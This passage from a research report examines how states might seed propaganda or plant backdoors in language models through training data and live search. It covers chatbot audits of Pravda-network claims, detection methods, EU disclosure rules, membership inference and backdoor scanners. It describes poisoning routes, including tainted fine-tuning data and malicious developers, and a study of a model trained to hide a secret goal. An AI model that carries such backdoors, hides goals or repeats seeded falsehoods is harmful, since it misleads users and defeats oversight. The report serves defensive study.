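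The models learned very little. Each secret response was a random string of at most ten tokens, and the researchers counted a token as correct if it was among the model's most likely choices, up to the top 20. For the largest model, the probability of getting the result by chance was below 10⁻⁵⁵, so the method clearly works as a hidden mark, but that is far from making an agent steal files.

An outside attacker would also face practical obstacles. The method assumes the attacker knows the target model's design and its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. It requires a lot of computing power, some of it to train a model used to work out the passages. These passages read as a jumble of words, so a quality classifier rejected all of them. The researchers also repeated passages in the training data, and deduplication would remove many of the repeats. They did not test whether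 the secret survives post-training.

### Whether any state has done it

No public report appears to show that a state has planted a backdoor in a deployed model. This is weak reassurance, because a working backdoor would stay hidden and commercial developers publish little about their training data. DFRLab's audit reported no hidden triggers, but it tested whether a model could complete known articles, and that test would not reveal a trigger. The known Israeli contract and the leaked Russian plans concern how chatbots frame their answers and what they tell users about politicians. Reporting on them does not mention triggers.

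A state that wanted to plant a backdoor might not use the open web. Souly and colleagues note that developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. Developers also download datasets and models that other people have published. *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft security article by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), discusses how poisoned versions of these can make coding agents run malicious code. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an outsider has to keep the poisoned share of the data small to avoid alerting the developer, while a malicious developer can poison as much as it likes. A government that controls a developer could therefore plant a backdoor without publishing anything on the web.

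The damage from a backdoor would depend heavily on what the model can do. A user of a chatbot that only writes text might see a strange or harmful answer, but in an agent with access to an organisation's files and servers, the same trigger could let an attacker take over the machine. Because nobody can guarantee that a web corpus is clean, Hu and colleagues recommend limiting an agent's permissions, isolating it from other systems and requiring a person to approve risky commands.

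## Whether chatbots repeat propaganda from training or from live search

Most of the evidence about finished chatbots comes from audits, in which researchers ask chatbots about false claims that a state has spread and count how many answers repeat them. Published rates range from 5% to about 70%, mainly because researchers asked different kinds of questions and counted different things. Nearly all these audits tested chatbots that could search the web, so they provide much more evidence about live search than about training.

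### NewsGuard's 33% and an attempt to repeat it

The most quoted rate comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Its report *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network 33% of the time. The test covered 15 false stories and included ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and smaller products such as Inflection's Pi, according to heise online's *Poisoning training data*. Gizmodo's *Russia Is ‘Grooming’ Global AI Models to Cite Propaganda Sources* reports that the chatbots repeated the claim in 33.55% of responses, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no answer in 18.22%. These percentages are consistent with a total of 450 responses, or three per story from each chatbot.

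One false story was that Volodymyr Zelenskyy had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, in Ukraine. Trump's company had never made it available there. Six of the ten chatbots in the audit repeated the story as fact, in many cases citing Pravda articles. Seven of the ten cited articles from the Pravda network at least once during the audit.

Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the Pravda network was infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data", which describes live search. Gizmodo reported that the network's articles were incorporated into the ten largest AI models, which sounds like training. The audit could not show that the models had been trained on the articles, because a chatbot that cites a Pravda article has usually just fetched it from the web.

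Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, repeated part of the test on 22 April 2025, about six weeks after NewsGuard published. They took five prompts from NewsGuard's report and wrote eight of their own. Three of these concerned broad claims that major news outlets had widely debunked, and five closely matched very specific claims in Pravda articles, for example about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. The researchers put every prompt to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern:

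13 prompts × 4 chatbots × 2 cities × 4 repetitions = 416 answers

Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 14 of those came from Gemini. Thirty-four answers (8%), almost all from Copilot, cited a Pravda site. Four of the 34 used the site to support a false claim. Of the other 30, about two-thirds either warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to known disinformation, and the rest presented it as one of several "conflicting reports".

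Alyukov and colleagues criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts and scoring rules, for using obscure prompts designed to get around safety filters, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that simply repeated it. An earlier NewsGuard audit suggests that the last problem is real but fairly small. In June 2024, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on stories from John Mark Dougan's fake news sites and reported that 31.75% of the answers repeated the stories' claims. According to a summary from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that figure included 29 of the 570 answers that repeated the claim with a disclaimer. Excluding them would lower the rate to 26.7%.

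Other differences between the tests probably matter more. Six of NewsGuard's ten chatbots were not in the second test, and developers may have fixed some of the answers after the bad publicity. NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reported a 24% failure rate on Pravda claims in May, counting non-answers as failures. The March rate would be 52% by the same measure. That November, Alena Radina, writing for UTS (2025), a university in Sydney, tried two of NewsGuard's prompts on ChatGPT and Copilot, including the one about Truth Social. Both chatbots called the claims false and linked to fact-checks, though Radina described her test as anecdotal.

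### Whether data voids explain the citations

Alyukov and colleagues argued that their results gave little support to the idea of LLM grooming and pointed to data voids, where a chatbot cites a Pravda site because its search finds nothing better. They reasoned that if grooming had worked, Pravda sites would turn up in answers to all kinds of prompts. But all 34 citations came in answers to NewsGuard's prompts or to prompts written to match Pravda articles, and none came in the 96 answers about broad, well-known claims.

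This is good evidence that people who ask ordinary questions rarely see the Pravda network's material. It is weaker evidence against seeding, because a data void explains why a search returns a page but not why somebody published it. A state could deliberately seek out and publish on neglected topics. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledged this possibility but thought it unlikely for the Pravda network, whose operators copy pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

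Their count of citations also can't show whether grooming works through training, because a model that had learned a claim from its training data could repeat it without any link. The researchers could not entirely rule out that chatbots had made up some of the false answers, but they considered this unlikely because several chatbots made the same false claims and none invented web addresses. They called the study preliminary because it covered few prompts and models.

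The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) sees no conflict between the two explanations, because it views data voids as something hostile states create and exploit. Its researchers based all their questions on topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claim in 70% of its 128 answers about contested or false claims, and Mistral Large did so in 71% of its 128. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Russian state media had reported that it had, but GDI says this was false. In one answer, Mistral simply confirmed the capture.

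GDI's results show that the risk is high when a user asks about a data void, which is consistent with both explanations. Because GDI tested only data voids, the results don't show how much lower the rate would have been on well-covered topics.

The largest audit fits the data-void explanation less well. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues studied AI search assistants around the 2026 Latvian election and found that hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented topics. The language of the question mattered much more. The assistants cited such sources in 34.6% of Russian answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones. They also cited them in 20.9% of Russian answers about that year's Swedish election, so Latvia's own Russian-language media can't be the whole explanation.

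A search in Russian presumably returns mostly pages in Russian, many of them from state media, even if the topic is covered very well in Latvian. State sources can therefore dominate a topic in one language even when it is well covered overall. This also helps explain why the Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the hostile citations, since a search engine that can return a story from a large state news agency is unlikely to return an obscure site's copy of it.

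The share of answers citing hostile sources did not rise before the Latvian election. A campaign aimed at voters would probably have raised it, although one that had finished publishing months earlier might not have.

### Citing a source and repeating a claim

A chatbot can cite RT to explain what the Russian government says, or repeat an RT story without citing anyone. Audits that count citations therefore measure something different from audits that count false claims. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that chatbots' answers were generally factual but rarely mentioned that a source belonged to a state.

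The Foundation for Defense of Democracies reported the highest citation rate for state-aligned media. In October and November 2025, its researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan, some neutral and some slanted, and ended every prompt with "Cite your sources." State-aligned media appeared in 57% of the answers. This category included Al Jazeera, which is mainly funded by Qatar and appeared 52% of the time, so the 57% mostly reflects one outlet. The figure would be far lower if Al Jazeera were counted as a legitimate news organisation instead.

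FDD did find more direct signs of Russian influence on sources. Pravda or the state news agency TASS appeared in answers to 20% of the neutral questions about Ukraine. When the researchers asked for the latest casualty figures, Claude cited Pravda, which did not appear in the first 100 Google results for the same question. FDD also found that the answers were often more balanced than their sources, so users who clicked through to check an answer could find something more slanted.

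*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an Institute for Strategic Dialogue study that counted only Russian sources, examines 300 answers about the war in Ukraine from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. About 18% cited a source connected to the Russian state, but only two links led to the Pravda network. Neutral questions produced such citations 11% of the time, slanted questions 18%, and requests for material to support a fixed pro-Russian view 24%. One of these requests came from a supposed journalist who wanted sources about Ukrainian refugees plotting terrorist attacks in Europe. A chatbot that searches for what the user asked for will have trouble avoiding propaganda when answering such requests.

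The British think tank Demos studied how chatbots handled claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an organisation founded by the late Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin and sanctioned by the EU. *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026), written by a co-author of the study, reports that 16.6% of 3,000 answers from five models served the operation's aim, and another 30.9% used its claims without warning that the source was sanctioned or illegitimate. InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) ("AI reproduces Russian fakes") adds that 52% directly refuted the disinformation. In one of the worst cases, a Mistral model confirmed a false story that senior Ukrainian officials were involved in mining cryptocurrency at state power stations.

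The answers in the Demos study cited the operation's content through 437 different links. Miller describes this as one source made to look like many. He also reports that 98% of the pages Demos checked let AI crawlers extract unlimited text, which he takes as a sign that the operation had prepared the pages for machines. This is weak evidence of intent, because pages generally allow such extraction unless their owners forbid it.

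Newer chatbots did better in a test that NPR ran with NewsGuard in July 2026. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) says the test used 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. For each story, the researchers wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had actually shelled. They put the 30 questions to six popular chatbots, which debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

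### Why the rates differ so much

The table compares the main results. The number of answers for NewsGuard is inferred from its percentages, and the number for NPR from its numbers of questions and chatbots.

| Audit | Chatbots | Size | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 10 | 450 answers | Repeats a Pravda claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 4 | 416 answers | Supports a false claim | 5% |
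| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 4 | 300 answers | Cites a Russian state source | 18% |
| FDD, March 2026 | 3 | About 180 questions | Cites state-aligned media, including Al Jazeera | 57% |
| Miller, July 2026 | 5 | 3,000 answers | Serves the operation's aim | 16.6% |
| NPR, July 2026 | 6 | 180 answers | Fails to debunk clearly | About 25% |
| GDI, October 2026 | 2 | 256 answers | Repeats a claim, with or without a warning | About 70% |
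| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, November 2026 | 4 | 18,263 answers | Cites a hostile-state source | 34.6% in Russian, 4.0% in Latvian |

The scoring method alone can change a result severalfold. GDI counted an answer as repeating a claim even if it added a warning, and by that measure Claude (70%) and Mistral (71%) did about equally badly. When Claude repeated a claim, it flagged or contradicted it 60% of the time and presented it as true 28% of the time, compared with 20% and 48% for Mistral. How often a model presents a claim as true matters more to users, and Claude did this in about 20% of all its answers (0.70 × 0.28) and Mistral in about 34% (0.71 × 0.48).

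An answer that includes a warning may not deserve to count as a success. When NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment, the chatbot attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The chatbot mentioned that it couldn't find official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph, so a reader who stopped after the first would have been misled. NPR counted mixed answers like this as failures.

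Failure rates can also mislead when they count non-answers. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) found failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese, but those rates combined false claims with refusals to answer, which are unhelpful but don't spread propaganda.

A chatbot can also give different answers to the same question. GDI asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times, and the answers ranged from finding no evidence of the capture to stating it as fact. In the test by Alyukov and colleagues, repeated Gemini answers disagreed about 17% of the time on whether to support a false claim, compared with 3–4% for the other three chatbots. If auditors ask each question only once, they could get a noticeably different result the next day, especially if they ask few questions.

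These rates don't measure how likely an ordinary user is to read propaganda, because the researchers deliberately chose subjects on which states had spread false claims. Google complained to NPR that the questions were "rare" and unlike normal use. That is a reasonable point, though rare questions can still matter during a war or an election. The companies could show how often people ask such questions by publishing aggregated data on real conversations, as Alyukov and colleagues recommend.

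### Tests that separate training from search

Only live search can explain some cases, because the claim was too new for any model to have learned it in training. On 20 October 2026, a fake video accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate in Texas, of misconduct. By 2 November, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools had repeated falsehoods from it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Schneier's post *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a harmless example, in which a journalist published an invented ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Google's Gemini and ChatGPT were repeating it less than 24 hours later, though Claude was not. Nothing could have entered the training data that quickly, despite the post's title.

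Changes in the chatbots also point to search. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that the rate of false claims in NewsGuard's audits had doubled in a year. During that year, companies had given chatbots web access and made them decline fewer questions. NewsGuard attributed the increase to both changes, but the audits can't show how much each contributed.

For older claims, the simplest test is to ask the same questions with search on and then off. If a chatbot repeats a claim only with search on, the claim probably came from a web page it fetched. If it still repeats the claim with search off, it may have learned the claim in training, or it may be repeating a false premise in the question, such as when it is asked why something happened that never did.

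Claims published after a model's training cutoff, the date of its latest training text, can help show whether the model learned earlier false claims in training. Suppose that, with search off, a model accepts 12% of false claims published before its cutoff and 10% of similar claims published after it. It can't have learned the later claims in training, so it must have accepted them by guessing or by accepting what the question assumed. Training could then explain only about two of the 12 percentage points.

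None of the audits in the table appears to have run this comparison. The 15 stories in NewsGuard's first audit had spread between April 2022 and February 2025, according to ITC.ua (2025), so some were probably old enough to be in training data and the newest almost certainly were not. Breaking the results down by date might have shown a difference, though only a rough one with 15 stories. NPR's stories first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, and its researchers tested chatbots on them in July with web access on, so most of the failures probably involved search.

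DFRLab tested completions from a base model, which rules out search as the source, but the model was trained before the Pravda network published most of its output. The language comparisons by Waight and colleagues suggest an effect through training, but not one from deliberately planted text.

Researchers can also study open models without connecting them to a search engine. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) compared four models that shared a base but were further trained for different language communities. The researchers asked about ten disputed subjects, including Crimea and the killings in Bucha, in Ukrainian, Russian and English. The model adapted for Ukrainian was the least resistant to Russian disinformation when questioned in Russian, and the one adapted for Russian rejected it most strongly. Because the models had the same base, their later training must explain much of the difference. The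 comparison can't show whether planted web text influenced their shared base.

Sometimes software that replaces a chatbot's answer, rather than training or search, determines what a user reads. A study described by the European Leadership Network found that Alice, the assistant from the Russian company Yandex, endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its Russian answers and refused to answer 86% of the same questions in English. In one case Alice wrote a truthful answer about the Bucha massacre, but the software replaced it with a refusal before the user could see it. Judging the model by that refusal would give the wrong idea of what it had learned.

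A model's training also affects whether it treats a page it retrieves as credible, so propaganda in the training data could make it more likely to accept propaganda in its search results. A test that only identifies which page supplied a claim would miss this effect. Comparing models with different training data but identical search results would reveal it, but none of these audits made that comparison.

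### Exclusion lists and other defences for live search

The most direct defence is a list of websites that the search step must skip. GDI tested a list of 191 sites with Claude. Without the list, these sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers, and with it, for only one. But Claude agreed with the false claims about as often either way, in 10 of the 34 answers in one condition and 13 in the other.

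The test had too few answers to show whether the list helped. If we treat the two groups as independent, the margin of error on the difference is about ±22 percentage points, so the list could have helped or hurt substantially. The test does show that removing the sites is much easier than removing the claims.

Chatbots probably cite Russian state media partly because other sites repost it. Maristany de las Casas found that ChatGPT cited an RT article about alleged Ukrainian war crimes in answers to Italian, Spanish and German prompts. The link went to an Azerbaijani site that had reposted the article, so a blocklist of RT's own domains would not have caught it. Grok also cited individual posts on X by RT journalists and pro-Russian influencers. Blocking those by domain would mean blocking all of X, which no developer could easily do.

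An exclusion list might remove useful information. In one answer about Volnoye, Claude warned that every report it had found came from Russian state media and that it could not find independent confirmation. It could give this warning because it had seen the state media reports. If a list had hidden those but left an unlabelled copy, Claude might have had less basis for a warning. A developer could avoid this by letting the model read listed pages with a label naming the publisher. Maristany de las Casas recommends either blocking Russian state sources or labelling them clearly.

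Developers don't seem to apply even the official lists consistently. In September 2026 Reporters Without Borders asked six chatbots for news from RT, Sputnik and other outlets under EU sanctions. *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia’s sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (Poukhli, 2026) reports that three provided full summaries with links and quotations, some after reaching web pages that stated the outlets were under sanctions. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) also covers the test. A user who asks for RT's news knows where it comes from, so this is more a failure to enforce sanctions than deception. But it shows that the companies had not blocked some of the easiest domains to identify.

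Monitoring a chatbot's links is not enough to check whether a list works. GDI found that Claude sometimes searched the web without citing sources, so GDI's researchers had to work out from the text of its answers which sources it had used. Claude also read more Russian state-aligned pages than Mistral did, but used fewer of them in its answers.

Other defences improve the good sources as well as removing bad ones. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search companies work with reputable news organisations to fill data voids, and pass on to chatbots the warnings that some search engines already show for poorly covered topics. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study in which chatbots checked facts better when researchers gave them selected evidence. It cautions that this would be difficult at scale, because someone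 has to keep the evidence up to date and deal with conflicting sources. The collection would probably not yet cover a newly invented story about a small village.

Ordinary search engines can also spread propaganda, and may do worse than chatbots at countering it. NPR found that chatbots left a false story completely unchallenged less often than search engines returned a first page whose relevant results gave only the false version. The AI summaries shown above search results failed more often than the links did, and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of the stories for which they appeared. Turning off a chatbot's live search would therefore not necessarily protect users, who might search for themselves and find the same pages without any warning.

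Fact-checks can help whether a chatbot draws on training data or live search. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools gave more inaccurate answers when doubtful sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. He and other researchers also found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data.

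## How seeding can be detected

Investigators could detect seeding on the web, in a training corpus or in a finished model. Anyone can inspect a public website, but usually only the developer can examine a commercial model's corpus and weights.

### Linking websites to one operator

A single slanted article rarely reveals who is behind it, so investigators look for signs that many apparently separate sites have the same operator. VIGINUM did this with the Pravda network. The French site shared a server address, page code, layout and outgoing links with four others. The sites for Ukrainian cities had the same browser-tab icon, and their code contained the string "ZOV", letters that Russian forces have painted on their vehicles. The server addresses led the analysts to the remaining 147 sites.

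Each of these signs is weak on its own. Hosting companies put unrelated customers on one server, and designers sell the same template many times. The "pravda" sites and the Ukrainian-city sites also used the same block of internet addresses, but the block belongs to Reg.ru, a hosting company with many other customers. Several signs together are much stronger evidence. If one site in 1,000 shared the server by chance and, independently, one in 1,000 shared the icon, only one in a million would share both. VIGINUM had high confidence that the two groups of sites belonged to the same infrastructure.

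Timing can reveal automation. On 29 November 2018, someone registered 30 of the older sites within a few minutes. The English site's Telegram channel posted only about 13% less between 1 and 6 a.m. than during the rest of the day. It exceeded nine posts in an hour only twice, which suggests software with a fixed limit.

The choice of sources is another clue. The Pravda sites name their source at the bottom of each article, so VIGINUM could list the Telegram channels that the French site copied most. Some of these channels had very few subscribers and were only a few months older than the site. An ordinary editor would be unlikely to find them, let alone rely on them. Low traffic is also weak evidence of seeding.

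### From the operator to a state

Identifying who runs the linked sites takes separate evidence. In its second report, VIGINUM found it in old archived pages, where a footer credited "development and technical support" to TigerWeb, a web development company in Simferopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea. Even older pages gave an email address belonging to the company's founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko, who had earlier worked for a regional enterprise under Crimea's information ministry. DFRLab's *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025), a separate investigation with CheckFirst, also linked the enlarged network to TigerWeb.

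VIGINUM could not identify TigerWeb's client. It noticed similarities with Inforos, a group of websites that the United States attributes to the GRU. In both networks, for example, many sites date from the years up to late 2013, very few from the next five years, and many from the period after that. One site in the Pravda network also used the Telegram channel of a writer for an outlet linked to Inforos. But VIGINUM said it could not formally confirm a direct link, and suggested only that TigerWeb might be working for an unknown operator.

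NATO's framework for attributing influence operations separates technical, behavioural and contextual evidence, and treats state responsibility as a matter of degree. The technical evidence that TigerWeb built the Pravda network is strong, but the evidence about who ordered it is mostly contextual. The EU sanctioned TigerWeb and its founder in 2025 for operating the network, according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026). That is a different accusation from trying to influence language models.

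### Tracking a known network

Once investigators have identified a network, they can record what it publishes. CheckFirst worked out how the Pravda sites' software supplies articles to their pages and used this to build a dataset that updates every hour. DFRLab's *Russia's Pravda network in numbers* introduced a public dashboard based on the data, which then covered 3.7 million articles. The dashboard breaks the articles down by site, country, language, source and time of publication, according to CheckFirst's *Pravda dashboard*.

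The dataset has since grown to more than 15 million articles from 88 sites in 47 languages, according to CheckFirst's *Resources*. The dashboard came out after March 2025, so CheckFirst added over 11 million articles in at most 21 months. If most of them were new, the network has been publishing more than six million a year, well above the American Sunlight Project's estimate of 3.6 million. But some may be older articles that the first version missed.

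CheckFirst also supplies the data to software that security analysts use to compare threats. The analysts can then check whether a new site shares hosting or registration patterns with a known operation. A model developer could use the same data to search a corpus.

### Why a small campaign is harder to see

These methods work on the Pravda network because its operators run many similar sites, copy everything and publish constantly. If a government instead paid for 60 original articles about the dam on one well-made website, there would be no sister sites to compare, no copied text to trace and no unusual publishing rate. The site might have few readers, as most specialist sites do. An investigator could still notice an anonymous owner or an undisclosed sponsor, but would first need a reason to look.

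Investigators learned about the smaller campaigns mainly from American disclosure filings and hacked files, and web forensics only helped confirm some details. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent campaigns that were large, careless, leaked or subject to American disclosure law.

### Searching an open corpus

The simplest way to look for seeding is to count the documents in a corpus that come from known propaganda domains. This requires each document's web address, which some corpora do not include. Waight and colleagues looked for Chinese state text in CulturaX, but two of the five collections that make up CulturaX lack reliable addresses. Their project page, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, therefore limits its domain counts to 141.1 million of the 189.5 million Chinese documents.

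Researchers can also match the text itself against a collection of known propaganda, which finds copies on any site. This method and a search by government domain can find very different documents. In CulturaX, government domains supplied 1.65% of the Chinese documents, and almost exactly the same share matched state-coordinated text. But few of the matching documents came from official sites, so roughly nine in ten documents from government domains did not match.

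Matching finds only text similar to what researchers have already collected. To look for a claim in other wording, they need to search the whole corpus. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine that keeps a sorted index of every position in the corpus, so it can count any phrase in trillions of tokens in a fraction of a second. An investigator could count how often the dam's name appears, then how often it appears near "crack", and read those documents. This would also give a rough estimate of the planted text's share of the topic.

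OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds long word-for-word matches between a model's answer and the model's training data, and displays the matching documents within seconds. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built it on Infini-gram. If an Olmo model wrote that engineers had hidden a crack in a dam, a user could see whether the same words occur in its training data and on which page.

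OLMoTrace's developers caution that a match does not prove that the model got the claim from that page. The same phrase may appear in hundreds of documents, and the model could have produced common words without learning them from any of the pages shown. The tool also misses claims that the model rewords. Still, it lets investigators check whether a suspected source is in the model's complete training corpus, which they can't do for a commercial chatbot.

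Without access to the training corpus, outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence. They can check whether Common Crawl archived a page, but they don't know whether a particular developer used the release containing that page or what the developer's filters removed.

### What the EU requires developers to disclose

The EU's AI Act could narrow this gap because it requires developers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission wrote the rules mainly to help copyright holders and other people enforce their rights, but its notice also mentions researchers who want to study a model's risks.

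The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires developers to list the domains from which their own crawlers collected the most content. Large companies must name the top 10% of domains by size of content, and smaller ones the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The latest Common Crawl release has only about 53 pages per host on average, so a propaganda site with tens of thousands of pages in a company's crawl would almost certainly make the list. The template also groups subdomains together, so all the sites under news-pravda.com would count as one domain.

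But the requirement has large gaps. It doesn't apply to pages that a developer takes from Common Crawl, because the template treats that archive as a public dataset, for which a name and a link are normally enough. Developers also don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources, or pages fetched by live search unless the model learns from them. A small site could fall below the 10% threshold, and a company doesn't have to answer questions about unlisted sites, though the European Commission recommends answering people with a legitimate interest.

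The largest developers have disclosed less than the template asks for. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the company used text from Common Crawl, but not which releases. Where the template asks for domain names, OpenAI lists only categories, such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals". OpenAI says it used a US government list of piracy sites to help filter the data, but mentions no list of propaganda sites or sanctioned outlets. Readers therefore can't tell whether the training data included RT, the Pravda network or the Hanover Institute.

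According to the summary, OpenAI crawled pages for GPT-6 Astra until about May 2026. It put the model on the EU market on 3 September. Planted text could therefore reach a commercial model in about four months, faster than the Olmo 3 example suggests, although OpenAI does not disclose how much of the recent text it used.

Other companies' summaries have similar problems. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, found 39 summaries by early August. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider had named the websites it crawled, and that most of those using Common Crawl had not identified the version. Without the version, researchers can't even check which pages were available to the developer.

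More summaries have appeared since. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80, along with 46 models that seem to need one but for which the group found none. It grades the summaries using a method from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). The French company Pleias and the Swiss model Apertus received A grades. None of the graded models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta scored above C+ for transparency. The A grades suggest that detailed disclosure is possible, though it may be easier for developers who already publish their data.

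The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026. Companies that don't comply can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reported in December in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. AIAL cites press reports that the office is investigating the summaries, but no fine appears to have been made public.

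Stricter enforcement could produce the missing domain lists, but it would not settle whether a particular article was in the training data, because the AI Office does not check individual works. A domain list would show that the developer used text from a site, but not what the model learned from it.

### Testing whether a model saw a text

If a model can recite a long, distinctive passage, its training data almost certainly included the passage or a copy of it. DFRLab used this test on RT's biolabs article. Membership inference aims to detect texts that a model was trained on but can't recite. A model usually predicts text from its training data slightly better than similar new text, so the test flags documents that the model predicts unusually well.

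Membership inference, which tries to determine whether a text was in a model's training data, works poorly on large language models. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested several versions of the method on models with up to 12 billion weights whose training data were public. Most did barely better than guessing, because the models had seen each text only about once among a huge number of others, so it left little trace. The researchers also found that some earlier successes were misleading. The texts from outside the training data were newer than the ones inside it, so the tests were partly detecting a text's date.

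A stronger method trains many comparison models, some with the text and some without it. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tried this on models with up to a billion weights. The method did better than guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in realistic conditions. AUC is the probability that a test ranks a random text from the training data above a random text from outside it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

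An AUC of 0.7 is too low to identify individual propaganda articles reliably. If the scores follow normal distributions, a test that wrongly flags 10% of texts that were not in the training data would catch only about 30% of those that were. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 Pravda articles were in a model's training data. The test would correctly flag about 30 of them and wrongly flag about 90 of the other 900, so about three-quarters of the flagged articles would be false positives.

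Testing many articles together is more promising than testing them one at a time, because the weak signals from each can be combined. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) combined several membership tests to determine whether a model had trained on a whole collection. It distinguished training text from unseen text in parts of a public corpus, with no false positives. The method requires a second set of documents that is similar to the collection but unseen by the model.

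The Pravda network might provide a good comparison. Common Crawl archived only some of its articles, and CheckFirst's dataset should include many of the others. Researchers could compare archived and unarchived articles from the same site and week, which would avoid the problem with dates. But the network copies its text from elsewhere, so a model could have seen the text of an unarchived article on another site. The test also requires the probabilities that a model assigns to each word of a given text, which commercial chatbots generally don't provide, so it would work best on open models.

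### Comparing answers

Researchers can also look for the effects of planted text in a model's answers, without knowing what was in its training data. Waight and colleagues did this by comparing answers in different languages, but their method would probably miss a campaign that shifted answers by the same amount in every language.

Comparing successive versions of a model could help detect the seeding of new claims. Suppose a government first published the story about the dam in March 2025. A model whose training data ended in 2024 can't have been trained on it, but its successor might have been. Researchers could ask both models about the dam with live search off, and also ask about similar false stories that the researchers had invented. If the newer model accepted the dam story more often but not the invented ones, it probably learned the story in training. An increase for both would suggest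 that the newer model had become more willing to accept what a question assumed.

Even a clear result would not identify the page responsible, since newspapers may have reported the story and others may have repeated it. An unusual detail can help identify the source. If a model repeated an invented detail that appeared only in one of the Social Design Agency's altered copies of Wikipedia, the source would be fairly clear. Researchers using this method need to save the planted pages before someone takes them down and check that nobody else published the detail.

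### Searching for hidden triggers

Comparisons like these would not reveal a backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a scanner that needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. Models tend to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor, so the scanner can get them to reproduce fragments of those examples. Triggers also produce unusual patterns in a model's internal activity and output, which help the scanner identify the relevant fragments.

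The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) that the researchers had trained to produce a fixed phrase, and found working triggers for five of six models that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

Even a low false-alarm rate would matter if backdoors are rare. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. Scanning 1,000 models would produce about ten false alarms and, usually, one real detection. An alarm should therefore lead to further tests, which are easier when the scanner also supplies a trigger that people can try.

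The scanner needs the model's weights, so outsiders can use it on open models but not on most commercial ones. It works best when the trigger and the response are fixed, and it would not help detect a default shift. The researchers tested it on models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a secret goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only question the model, failed. Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and the goal was not propaganda. But the result suggests that a developer, or an outside auditor with similar access, has a much better chance than the public of finding a planted behaviour.

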